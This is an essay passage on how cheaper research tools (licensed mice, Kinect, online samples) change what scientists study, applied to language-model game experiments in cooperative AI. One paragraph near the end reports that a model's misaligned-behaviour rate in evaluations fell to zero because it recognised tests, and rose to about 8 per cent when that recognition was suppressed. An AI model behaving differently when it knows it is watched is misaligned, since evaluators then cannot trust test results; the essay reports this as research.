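In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used this difference to estimate the effect of easier access. They collected 2,171 articles that each introduced a new mouse, and counted each article's citations up to 2006. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the others served as the comparison group. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the affected group with the change in the comparison group over the same years. Anything that raised or lowered all mouse research equally, such as a larger government budget, therefore does not affect the estimate.

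Citations to the affected mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the comparison group. Murray and colleagues then split the citing papers by whether their senior author, institution, keywords or journal had appeared before in papers citing the same mouse.

| Change in citations | New to that mouse | Seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% |
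| Journals | +38% | +20% |

Only the journal figure in the last column is clearly distinguishable from zero. The keywords are the best evidence that the research widened. If the extra papers had repeated earlier work, familiar keywords would have become more common too, but they did not.

However, "new" here means new to research on a particular mouse. A senior author who switched to a Cre-lox mouse after ten years of working with Knock-out mice counts as new, so the figures include researchers who switched mice as well as those who entered the field. Likewise, a keyword can be new to research on one mouse but common in the rest of biology.

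The study also provides little evidence about crowding out. The 130 affected mice received roughly 1,700 citations a year between them, so a 30 per cent rise is about 500. The Knock-out mice received about 40,000. Even if every extra citation had been diverted from the Knock-out mice, they would have lost just over 1 per cent, and the method would have counted that loss as part of the general trend. The published version provides somewhat better evidence. In it, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) report that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Creating a mouse takes far longer than ordering one, so in this case researchers kept doing the slow work even when quicker work became easier.

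### A $150 motion sensor

On 4 November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a sensor that let people play video games by moving their bodies. A week later a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, released software that connected it to other devices, and researchers began using it to record movement in three dimensions. The cameras they had used before cost between $10,000 and $20,000, while Kinect cost $150. Kinect also did much of the processing that researchers had previously had to program themselves, so a novice could use it.

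Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, studied what this did to computer scientists and electrical engineers. Their sample included 12,549 researchers who had published on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 who first did so afterwards. They matched both groups with researchers who did not work on motion sensing but had similar earlier publications, numbers of co-authors and ranges of subjects. To measure breadth, they used an algorithm to sort the abstracts of all the papers into about 50 topics. The table shows how much each group changed relative to its matches between 2007–2010 and 2011–2014.

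| | Already in motion sensing | Joined after Kinect | Joined after Kinect, motion-sensing papers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics a year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New co-authors a year | +5% | +59% | +30% |

Researchers already working in motion sensing moved into slightly more topics, and the most specialised of them changed the most. One adapted her work to virtual reality, and another worked on diagnosing malaria. One of those who joined the field later, a specialist in sound, combined audio with video to detect seizures in infants.

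The figures for researchers who joined the field later probably overstate Kinect's effect, because Furman and Teodoridis selected them by what they did after the launch. Anyone who takes up a new subject, whatever the reason, is likely to publish on more topics than a colleague who doesn't. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers removes only the most direct part of this bias. A researcher who had just gained a larger laboratory might have bought a Kinect and also published more on everything else, and matching on earlier careers cannot rule that out. The estimates for people already in the field avoid this problem and are much smaller.

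Both groups in the table consist of existing researchers, so it shows switching and breadth but not entry. To measure entry, Furman and Teodoridis counted authors who appeared in the database for the first time. In 2010, 1,502 of these new authors, or 1 per cent, had a motion-sensing paper in their first year. By 2014 the number had risen to 2,985, or 2.5 per cent. These counts have no comparison group, so some of the growth might have happened without Kinect.

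The topic counts also measure the breadth of individual researchers, which can increase while the field narrows. Suppose one person works only on bargaining and another only on auctions. If both then divide their time between the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, each covers twice as many subjects, but the field has lost bargaining and auctions and still covers only two. Likewise, Clifton and Tewolde, theorists who have taken up language models, each work on more topics than they used to, but this doesn't show that cooperative AI as a whole covers more.

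Furman and Teodoridis think that reducing the skill required mattered more than reducing the cost, at least for established laboratories, whose other costs were much larger than the price of a camera. They allow that the price may have determined whether outsiders tried the sensor at all. Language-model game experiments also require less skill and less money, which suggests that their largest effect would be on people who had never trained agents or run experiments with human players.

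### Online samples in social psychology

After 2011, social psychologists began to worry that many of their published results were false positives, meaning that the reported effects did not exist. Journals responded by asking for more statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Increasing power usually requires more participants, whom researchers could recruit cheaply through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

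Kai Sassenberg and Lara Ditrich (2019) suspected that psychologists would manage larger samples by putting fewer resources into everything else. For *Research in Social Psychology Changed Between 2011 and 2016*, their assistants, who did not know the expected result, classified 1,300 studies from four leading journals. The figures for 2009 and 2018 cover only two of the journals.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2016 | 2018 |
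|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participants per study | 117 | 120 | 179 | 195 |
| Studies run entirely online | 6.0% | 11.4% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Studies using only self-report | 46.1% | 38.8% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| Studies per article | 2.22 | 2.55 | 3.15 | 3.48 |

In a self-report study, participants answer questions about themselves, and nobody observes what they do or how well they perform a task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Psychology Research Today Has More Participants, Online Studies, Self-Report Measures* points out that what people report about their choices often differs substantially from what they do. Studies with larger samples were more likely to be online and to use only self-report.

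Between 2011 and 2016, the share of studies that used something besides self-report fell by about a third, from 61 to 42 per cent. The number of such studies per article fell by only about a sixth, from 1.56 (61 per cent of 2.55 studies) to 1.31, because articles contained more studies in 2016. Some of the shift towards self-report came from adding cheap studies to articles, and some from dropping expensive measures.

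These figures describe studies, not individual researchers, so they can't show whether newcomers ran the online studies or established psychologists gave up laboratory work. They also don't cover which questions the studies asked, only which methods they used. Sassenberg and Ditrich fear that a change in methods could eventually narrow the questions, and even make some fields of great social importance disappear, but they did not measure this.

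The cause is also uncertain, because they had no comparison group of psychologists without access to online participants. They acknowledge that researchers may have lost trust in behavioural measures after failed replications, or become more comfortable with online studies. Arslan (2019), in *How methods and practices changed after the replication crisis in social psychology*, plotted their data and was not convinced that demands for larger samples had weakened measurement. He wanted to see other signs of rigour, such as the length and reliability of questionnaires. He also noticed that articles were reporting more studies, although he knew of few reformers who had asked for that, so several things were evidently changing at once.

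*From Modems to Mobile Apps* notes that psychologists were already complaining about the move to self-report before web-based research took off, though it says the web very likely made the problem worse. It cites Anderson and colleagues (2019) for "MTurkification", a name critics gave to the result.

One of the four journals, the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, allows a rough comparison because its guidelines did not stress statistical power until 2016, too late to affect the articles it published that year. Its share of studies using only self-report did not change between 2011 and 2016, while the share rose in the other three. By 2018 most of the differences between the journals had disappeared. Researchers who published there could recruit people online as easily as anyone else, so cheap participants alone probably did not cause the move to self-report. But this is only one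 journal, and it had relied less on self-report than the others to begin with.

### What decided the direction

The two mouse agreements removed different obstacles, and research grew in the area each obstacle had held back. This is the clearest clue to why a cheaper tool favours some questions over others. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get. Once laboratories could order them, citations from basic research journals rose by 120 per cent and citations from applied journals did not change. That estimate rests on only 28 mice, so its size is less certain than its direction. Academics could already get Onco mice, but anyone who used them to develop a treatment risked a claim from DuPont. Removing that risk raised applied citations by 57 per cent and left basic ones unchanged.

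Researchers used to have to train agents or recruit people before they could watch anyone play a game, which held back studies of behaviour, such as whether a player forgives or free-rides. Language models removed that need. They don't remove the main obstacles to work on commitment and conflict, which include working out how rival governments could enforce a contract, proving that an auction is safe from manipulation, and giving a threat real consequences. If the pattern found with the mice holds here, behavioural studies should have grown much faster than work on commitment and conflict.

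In social psychology, professional rewards can lead researchers to use a cheap tool in place of one that gives better evidence. Suppose a laboratory session costs £15 a person and an online questionnaire £1. Raising the sample from 120 to 180 people adds £900 to the cost of the laboratory study but only £60 to that of the questionnaire. A journal that asks for more participants but changes nothing else therefore widens the cost gap between observing behaviour and using questionnaires. Teigen (2018), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Finger Movements*, similarly blames the near disappearance of behavioural studies from a leading journal on the ease of collecting questionnaire data and on pressure to publish articles containing many studies and to get approval from ethics boards. In his view, the use of online participants reinforced a trend that these pressures had already produced.

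The same could happen in cooperative AI if reviewers ask for more checks without asking for more realistic settings. At the prices assumed earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, running a ten-round game 20 times in each of nine wordings costs about $150. The same checks on a simulation that costs $50 a run would cost $9,000. Sensible demands for robustness would therefore encourage researchers to use simple payoff-table games. Funders who exclude toy systems discourage this, but researchers can run most simple experiments without their money.

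Researchers may also neglect a hard problem because they know what an easy one will yield. Suppose each of ten researchers can choose either a familiar problem, which is certain to give them a result worth 5, or one of ten hard problems. Each hard problem has a 10 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough worth 30 to everyone in the field, and further breakthroughs add nothing. Taking on a hard problem raises a researcher's own expected payoff by at most 3, so all ten choose the familiar problem and get 5. If each took a different hard problem, the chance of at least one breakthrough would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 per cent, and each researcher would expect 19.5. They would do this if the familiar problem were not available, so the reliable, publishable option has created a social dilemma among them.

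The prisoner's dilemma is this kind of option for someone with access to a language model, because the design exists, the baseline is known, and almost any cooperation rate would be a reportable result. But the example assumes that a researcher can work on only one problem. Someone who runs an experiment in an afternoon still has time for other problems, so the argument applies mainly to people who build a whole project around such games, or whose reputation and next grant come to depend on them.

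### How far the comparison holds

Language-model game experiments resemble Kinect most in letting people with little specialist training do work that used to require a laboratory or months of programming. Gao and Raffo, who list a high school as their affiliation, would probably not have trained reinforcement learning agents instead. If most of the growth in studies of simple games comes from people like them, the experience with Kinect suggests looking for displacement among researchers who were already in the field. Kinect's effects on that group were modest and tended to broaden their work.

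Language-model game experiments resemble online psychology in the evidence they produce. Psychologists can use a questionnaire instead of observing what people do, and cooperative AI researchers can have a model choose from a payoff table instead of observing an agent at work. In both cases the cheap measure may not predict the expensive one. Language models also spare researchers the ethics approval that Teigen mentions. But psychologists can use the web for more than questionnaires. *From Modems to Mobile Apps* gives the example of Freihaut and Göritz, who studied how participants type. CoopEval similarly uses a cheap method to study contracts and mediators.

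The comparison with language models is weaker because researchers study the models themselves, whereas they used Kinect to study other things. They therefore had reasons besides cost to take up language models. The price of mice fell because of a legal agreement whose timing surprised the people who used them, and Microsoft had designed Kinect for games. In those cases, a change in research after the event is good evidence that access caused it. The evidence is weaker for language models because their price, ability and importance all changed together.

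Language models are also replaced faster than mouse strains. A mouse strain stays much the same from year to year, so laboratories can build on each other's results, and the effects of easier access grew with time. In the first three years after the two-year adjustment period, citations to the affected mice were 22 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, and later they were 43 per cent higher. The increase in new keywords grew from 18 to 41 per cent. By that standard, three years of language-model games may be too short to judge, and the repetitive early studies may be followed by more varied ones, as the first prisoner's dilemma experiments were followed by CoopEval. But researchers also rerun old experiments on each new model, and Murray and colleagues' data include no equivalent of this.

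An economist could still look for an event like the Kinect launch, such as a company awarding free credits by lottery or ending access in one country, and compare the later work of researchers who had access with that of researchers who did not. The comparison would have to start with what both groups were doing beforehand, to avoid the selection problem in the Kinect study. It would also be hard to find researchers who had lost all access to language models, because small open models run on a consumer graphics card, as Bin Tareaf's did. A researcher who lost access to the commercial models could still run simple games at home. Long simulations with frontier agents would be much harder to replace, so losing access might push researchers towards simple games.

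## How to tell harmful drift from a sensible response to lower costs

When one kind of study becomes much cheaper, researchers should run more of them, including some that were not worth running before. A move toward simple games since 2023 could therefore be a sensible response to lower costs. It becomes harmful if researchers keep adding cheap studies when the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

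### Return per unit of cost

One way to compare two kinds of study is to divide the value of the next study of each kind by its cost. This return usually falls as studies accumulate, because researchers answer the most useful questions first and then mostly refine the answers.

In 1879 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published an economic model of how scientists select projects, according to *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994). In a passage reprinted as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce advises researchers to begin with the study that offers the highest return, continue until starting another would offer an equal return, and then divide their work so that the returns from both stay equal.

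Suppose, with invented numbers, that the *n*th simple-game study is worth 100/*n* and costs 1, while the *m*th commitment study is worth 1,000/*m* and costs 50. Their returns per unit of cost are 100/*n* and 20/*m*, which are equal when *n* = 5*m*. Twenty game studies and four commitment studies are a balanced mix, because the latest study of each kind returned 5. With 200 game studies and four commitment studies, the latest game study returned only 0.5, a tenth as much as the latest commitment study. A fifth commitment study would return 4, about eight times as much as the next game study.

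If a game study used to cost 10, the balanced mix was two game studies and four commitment studies, for the same total spending of 220. When the cost falls to 1, commitment's share of the studies drops from two-thirds to one-sixth, but researchers still run four commitment studies and spend ten-elevenths of the budget on them. In this example, a sensible response to lower costs therefore reduces commitment's share. A fall in the number of commitment studies would be more worrying.

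How many cheap studies are too many depends on how quickly the value of each additional study falls. If the *n*th study is worth 100/*n*, total value grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of studies, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that research fields tend to follow this pattern, but that returns may be higher at the very start of a field. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler suggesting that output in young fields grows with the square root instead. If the *n*th game study in the example were worth 100/√*n* and the *m*th commitment study 1,000/√*m*, the balanced mix would be 25 game studies for each commitment study. With 200 game studies and four commitment studies, the latest commitment study would have returned only 1.4 times as much as the latest game study. Language-model game experiments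 are only a few years old, so this slower decline may describe them better.

The harm also depends on who did the extra studies. With the original numbers, going from 20 game studies to 200 costs 180 and adds about 228 in value, while three more commitment studies would cost 150 and add about 510. If the people who ran the extra game studies could have done the commitment studies instead, the field gave up more than half the value it could have added. If they were all newcomers who could not have worked on commitment, the field gained about 228 without giving up any commitment studies.

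### Why researchers may overshoot

The 200th study of its kind helps its author's career about as much as the 5th. In the example, the 5th game study is worth 20 to the field and the 200th is worth 0.5. If each adds 10 to its author's career, the incentive to write another never falls, and a commitment study would have to add 500 to offer the same return. This assumption exaggerates the problem, because reviewers reject some repetitive papers. However, authors can use each new language model to present an old design as new.

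Avoiding the familiar option may not be worth the risk for a researcher. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), which analysed published research on chemicals, concludes that pursuing unexpected findings doesn't bring enough citations to justify the risk. It suggests funding scientists instead of projects, though it does not recommend risky strategies for everyone.

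Research could drift toward simple games without anyone planning their career cynically. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) compares the spread of research methods to the evolution of giraffes' necks, which grew longer without any giraffe stretching its neck, because giraffes with long necks had more offspring. A method can similarly spread because the researchers who use it are more successful.

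*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that too many researchers can work on the same problem even when they receive the full value of what they discover. For example, suppose two researchers can choose between a problem worth 10 and a problem worth 6. A researcher working alone has a 50 per cent chance of solving either one. Two researchers working on the same problem have a 75 per cent chance of solving it between them, and they split the reward. If both choose the more valuable problem, they expect 7.5 in total, or 3.75 each. If one moved to the other problem, the expected total would rise to 5 + 3 = 8, but the one who moved would expect only 3, so both stay where they are.

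In the full model, too many researchers choose work with a high expected return per unit of effort. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that this may not be the most valuable work, and may consist of small advances in a fertile area. *Innovations, Innovators and Knowledge Transfer*, a summary of the research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that too many researchers work on easily solvable problems. The prisoner's dilemma sounds much like such a research topic, but the model assumes a fixed number of researchers, so it applies less well if cheap experiments bring in new people.

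Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising work that is less profitable or less likely to succeed. Funders do something like this when they pay for commitment research but exclude toy systems. Knowing what to subsidise is difficult. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms may race toward easy but less valuable projects, and may also choose difficult ones because they can keep more of the proceeds. To correct such choices, a funder has to consider inventions that somebody could have made but did not.

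*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models self-interested scientists who weigh the recognition from a major discovery against what they would give up by setting other projects aside. Their choices can spread them efficiently across problems, but this isn't guaranteed. Even sharing partial results can slow progress on a problem if it deters important researchers from working on that problem. The theory therefore gives reasons to look for overshoot, but it doesn't establish that cooperative AI has overshot.

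### The dispute over easy problems

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about their own field. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most of them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that they work on easy problems instead of the ones that humanity's survival may depend on solving.

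Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. One spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and gives up. The other works on something easier and produces some toy results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Over time the field fills with people like the second newcomer. Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so the mechanism alone does not show that anything has gone wrong.

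One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress extra work is likely to bring. Leo Gao objected that early work can look superficial and still lead to progress. He recalled that critics used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and that many academics disliked GPT-2, a predecessor of today's language models. Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attempt to solve it. His test is whether the work will still be relevant after the rest of the problem has been solved and other things have changed unpredictably.

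*Focus on the Hardest Part First* makes a more specific argument for starting with the hard problem. If a plan needs solutions to several problems and one of them may be unsolvable, work on the others may be wasted. Suppose safe trade between rival agents needs both a good form of contract and a way to enforce it, and researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding the first and a 10 per cent chance of finding the second. If each attempt costs 50 and they stop after a failure, starting with enforcement costs 55 on average, while starting with the contract costs 95.

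But if the contract study costs only 1, it is better to start with it. That order costs 46 on average, compared with 50.1 for starting with enforcement, because there is a small chance the researchers will learn that the plan will fail before they spend anything on enforcement. Low cost can therefore justify doing the easy part first, as Tewolde and colleagues did when they tested contracts that the program enforced, but not repeating it while nobody works on enforcement.

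Supporters of simple games can also point to sciences that began with simple systems. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance by crossing pea plants, and geneticists later learned a great deal from fruit flies. These organisms were useful because the same rules apply to many others, including people. There is much weaker evidence that behaviour in simple games carries over to other settings, so the comparison is a better argument for testing whether it does than for taking more measurements of cooperation rates.

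Training newcomers is a better reason to run the 200th study, because a newcomer may learn as much from running it as another did from running the 5th. If each study also gave its author training worth 3.5, the 201st game study in the earlier example would return about 4, about the same as the next commitment study. The value of this training to cooperative AI depends on how many newcomers stay and take on harder problems.

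Work on commitment or conflict may also be premature if the agents it concerns do not yet exist. Tilli, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, agrees that it is hard to do meaningful work on risks that come from properties current models lack. In the example, if the next commitment study had a one-in-eight chance of applying to later agents, its expected return would fall from 4 to 0.5, no better than that of another game study. But results about how current models play can go out of date even sooner, and a proof about program games does not depend on which language models exist.

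Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studies what happens inside AI models and had hoped to reverse-engineer them almost completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how the team changed its approach to this distant problem. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks, which researchers can carry out on today's models to measure progress toward a larger goal. When only very limited proxies exist, the team thinks it is usually best to wait for more capable models. Tilli disagrees with waiting in the case of cooperation and proposes studying agents' separate properties in the meantime.

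The team learned the importance of a good proxy from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Researchers found versions that reconstructed this activity more accurately, but they could infer little from the better scores about whether the tool was useful. They learned more by trying it on practical tasks, and it helped with some and disappointed on others. The team now asks whether success on a task would convince them that they were closer to their real goal. By that standard, a researcher who gets two language models to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma should be able to say what the result implies about agents that can make threats or break agreements.

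Cheap research could also do harm without displacing other work. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that solving problems company leaders already understand may lead them to release AI systems sooner, while more obscure problems remain unsolved. Similarly, a company reassured by high cooperation rates could release agents without anyone having tested how they respond to threats. The essay also credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the counterargument that work on well-understood problems may provide knowledge and skills needed for the obscure ones.

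### Five checks

Nobody knows how valuable the 200th game study is, so an outsider cannot calculate whether the field is out of balance, but they can look for signs that are easier to observe.

| What to check | Evidence for harm | Evidence against harm |
|---|---|---|
| Are the authors entrants or switchers? | Many used to work on harder problems and now do less on them | Most are new to the field, or have kept up their earlier work |
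| Does growth follow API access and price cuts? | Cheap studies grow soon afterwards, while costlier studies of language models do not | Growth follows something else, such as a funder's call, so low cost is not to blame |
| Does later work on harder problems use the results? | Hardly anyone uses them except authors of other simple-game studies | Researchers use them to design studies of commitment, mechanism design or conflict |
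| Do findings survive a change of model? | Most do not, and people go on relying on them | Most do, or people treat them only as measurements of one model |
| Does each study name the 2020 question it bears on? | Few authors can say what their results would change | Most name a specific question and say which results would change the answer |

Evidence of harm depends on both who produced the studies and whether anyone used them. If switchers produced studies that nobody used, that would be strong evidence of harm. If entrants produced them, the field may have lost little besides the entrants' time. Switchers may have made a good choice if their results helped others study commitment.

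Separating harmful drift from a sensible response would require looking up what each co-author had published before their first language-model game experiment, because co-authors of the same paper may have different histories. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied a social dilemma. One of its four authors, Joel Leibo, was not new to the field, having co-written a 2017 reinforcement learning study of how agents use a shared resource. That study was not about any of the three harder problems (commitment, mechanism design and conflict), and judging by these two papers alone, he changed his method but not his problem. Only co-authors who reduced their work on the harder problems count as evidence of crowding out.

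Even a careful count of people who switched problems would miss those who gave up on a hard problem and left the field. An outsider could look for these losses by comparing, for each problem, how long people who started on it stayed in the field before and after 2023. New entrants can also crowd out work on harder problems if they take up supervisors' time or fellowship places that would have gone to people doing that work.

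Timing can show whether low cost caused a change, but not whether the change did harm, since a sensible response would also follow a price cut. Whoever checks the timing should list the dates of new access and price cuts before looking at the papers, and allow some months for researchers to finish their studies. The comparison with costlier studies matters because greater interest in language models would increase the number of both cheap and costly studies, whereas low cost should mainly increase the number of cheap ones. Access may matter more than price, because once 100 games cost $84, halving the price saves a researcher only $42.

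Peirce thought that knowledge leading to other knowledge was more valuable the more trouble it saved. CoopEval built on earlier findings in this way, because reports of uncooperative reasoning models gave Tewolde and colleagues a problem to solve. A mention in a list of related work would not be enough to show such influence, so someone has to judge whether the later researchers would have designed their study differently without the earlier result. One influential study is also little evidence that the other 199 were useful, and slow work on harder problems may not yet have had time to use the newest results.

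Researchers who rerun an experiment on a newer model should decide in advance what would count as replicating the finding, such as an effect in the same direction. They should also check who cites the finding afterwards, because a finding that fails to replicate does harm only if somebody still relies on it. New models can also change what a test measures. The Google DeepMind team describes how the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests dropped to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A sudden rise in cooperation could likewise occur because a new model recognises the test.

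Authors can easily add a sentence connecting their study to a question in Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 agenda, especially if funders start asking for such a sentence. The agenda is also so broad that almost any game study relates to one of its topics, understanding other agents. Authors should therefore name a specific question and say which results would change their answer. For example, a study that varies the chance of a contract being enforced could ask whether agents still sign when enforcement is unreliable. If they sign just as readily, that would suggest they do not understand the risk.

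This requirement would exclude some good exploratory work if it were applied to every paper. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have done so. An outsider should therefore look at the proportion of studies that meet the requirement, since a single study that fails it may still be valuable.
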